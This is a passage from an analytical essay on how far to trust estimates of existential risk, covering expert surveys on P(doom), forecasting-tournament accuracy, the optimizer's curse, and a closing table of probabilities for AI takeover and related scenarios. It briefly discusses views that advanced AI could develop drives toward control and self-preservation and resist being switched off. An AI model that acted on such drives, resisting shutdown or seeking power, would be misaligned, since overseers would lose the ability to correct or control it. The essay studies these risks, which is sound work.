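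How much a problem deserves also depends on how much good the money would do. Elga et al. (2025) gave people a budget to divide among several possible disasters, and worked out the division that would maximise the chance of surviving all of them. For two disasters, that chance is

P(survive both) = (s₁ + a₁ × v₁) × (s₂ + a₂ × v₂).

Here s is the chance of surviving a disaster if nobody spends anything on it, v is the share of the budget spent on it, and a is how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. Suppose one disaster has a 20% probability, which the whole budget could cut to 18%, and another has a 5% probability, which the whole budget could cut to 1%. With no spending, the chance of surviving both is 76%. Spending the whole budget on the larger risk raises it to 77.9%, while spending it on the smaller one raises it to 79.2%, so the smaller risk should get the money.

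In Elga et al.'s example task, people's average allocations differed from the best ones. So a preference for more work on a problem can reflect the size of the risk, how neglected it is, how easy it is to reduce, or a mistake in weighing these factors. Respondents may also have interpreted "more" differently. Some may have been dividing a fixed budget, where more work on one problem means less on another, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow.

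### Why the experts disagree

Individual estimates of the danger from AI range from almost nothing to near-certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has put it below 1%. To find out what lies behind such differences, Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

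Field asked the experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards control and self-preservation. The clusters overlap more than public debate suggests. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

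Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link is weak in other cases. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power and self-preservation useful) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

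As a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. This doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments, though a few minutes' reading covers little of the literature. The sample is also small and possibly unrepresentative, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of those were safety researchers.

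If experts have two incompatible pictures of AI, an average of their estimates may describe nobody's view. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group believes the ordinary average, about 10%, or the geometric mean, about 1.5%, and these two averages differ more than sixfold.

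Asking more people doesn't solve this. In the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, half of the 2,778 respondents gave a probability of at least 5% to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and another researcher complains that the questions named no mechanism for human extinction. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answers that it is worth knowing whether researchers are worried. I agree, but a survey that names no mechanism can't help divide the risk among scenarios.

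### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' predictions.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no sign that it beat the rule that the trend would continue.

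Experts and superforecasters had similar overall scores but differed greatly on AI. Four questions asked how well AI systems would do on three academic tests and when they would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. In both subjects, experts had expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters had, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

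The AI results should increase our trust in the experts' extinction estimates only modestly. All four questions depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the Olympiad question alone favours them by less than 4 to 1. This is also evidence about who understood the pace of AI, and a person can be right about the pace but wrong about whether fast progress ends in a takeover. The forecasts about AI and biology erred in both directions, which is another reason not to trust any group too much.

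The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the record so far gives no good reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. Skill may still matter for long-range forecasts, because the test covered only 38 questions over three years and the groups differed little in accuracy. More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

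### Probabilities that nobody can score

If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance per century and another gives it 0.01%, both expect to get through this century safely, so a safe century provides almost no evidence about which of them is right. It would take about 300 centuries without the disaster for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Yet they disagree by a factor of 100 about how much effort the danger deserves.

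Another problem is that a question about extinction can only resolve as "no" while anyone is left to check, so someone who always answers "zero" will have a perfect record for as long as humanity survives. The 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring gives participants a reason to think carefully about what other careful people would say, but it also rewards any mistake they all share.

Researchers can sometimes use data from smaller disasters to estimate the risk of larger ones, for instance by extending the pattern of deaths from past terrorist attacks. But titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

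Very small estimates can also change enormously with the form of the question, as the public's did when they were given in odds rather than percentages.

Ranking dangers by rough estimates tends to put overestimated ones at the top, a bias called the optimizer's curse. Suppose three dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a seven in eight chance that at least one estimate will be 10%, so the danger at the top of the list will usually look ten times more likely than it is. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a longer list and found that the top danger was typically overestimated by a factor of more than 50,000. titotal warns that this factor could itself be wrong by orders of magnitude, and says they are not a specialist.

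The bias is real, and it should affect estimates for AI takeover and engineered pandemics most, because those are both high and uncertain. The figure of 50,000 depends on a guess about how wide the errors are. Forecasters who lower their estimates when the evidence is thin have already corrected for some of the bias. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the highest estimates in a list like Ord's, but not to divide the top one by 50,000.

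People still offer numbers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". A month later, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question is too complicated to think through. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific when no data support it. Such figures can also change when people repeat them, as when Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

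The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't use these forecasts at all. The spread of estimates is a reason not to put 25% or 0.38% straight into a cost-benefit calculation. It is a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability estimate, a very low one.

### Which estimates exist

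The table below gathers the main estimates for the three scenarios. The sources don't give the probability of a bad outcome without the scenario, so the two columns on outcomes are upper limits on how much each scenario raises the risk. Subtracting that baseline would change little for takeover, because the superforecasters' total for extinction by 2100 was 1%, which is small beside 25%. It would remove over half of the superforecasters' 1.8% for human-caused catastrophe.

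The likelihoods also cover different things. Those for takeover are about AI, while those for human-caused catastrophe include nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens whether or not AI plays a part. The LEAP panel's forecasts suggest that rapid AI progress would roughly double the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, but those forecasts also count takeovers.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Extinction, if it happens | Existential catastrophe of any kind, if it happens | Kind of evidence |
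|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5.4% by 2070 (Carlsmith, 2021); 22% (Christiano, 2023) | About 25% (Greenblatt) | 95%, if the loss of power is permanent (Carlsmith) | Argument, tests of AI agents, real incidents, personal judgement |
| Human-caused catastrophe | 4.8% (superforecasters) or 11% (experts) by 2100 | 1.8% (superforecasters) or 14% (experts) | Empty | Past wars and epidemics, climate models, a laboratory trial, forecasts |
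| Lock-in | Empty | Empty | Empty | Argument, historical cases, simulations, chatbot data, a forecast about democracy |
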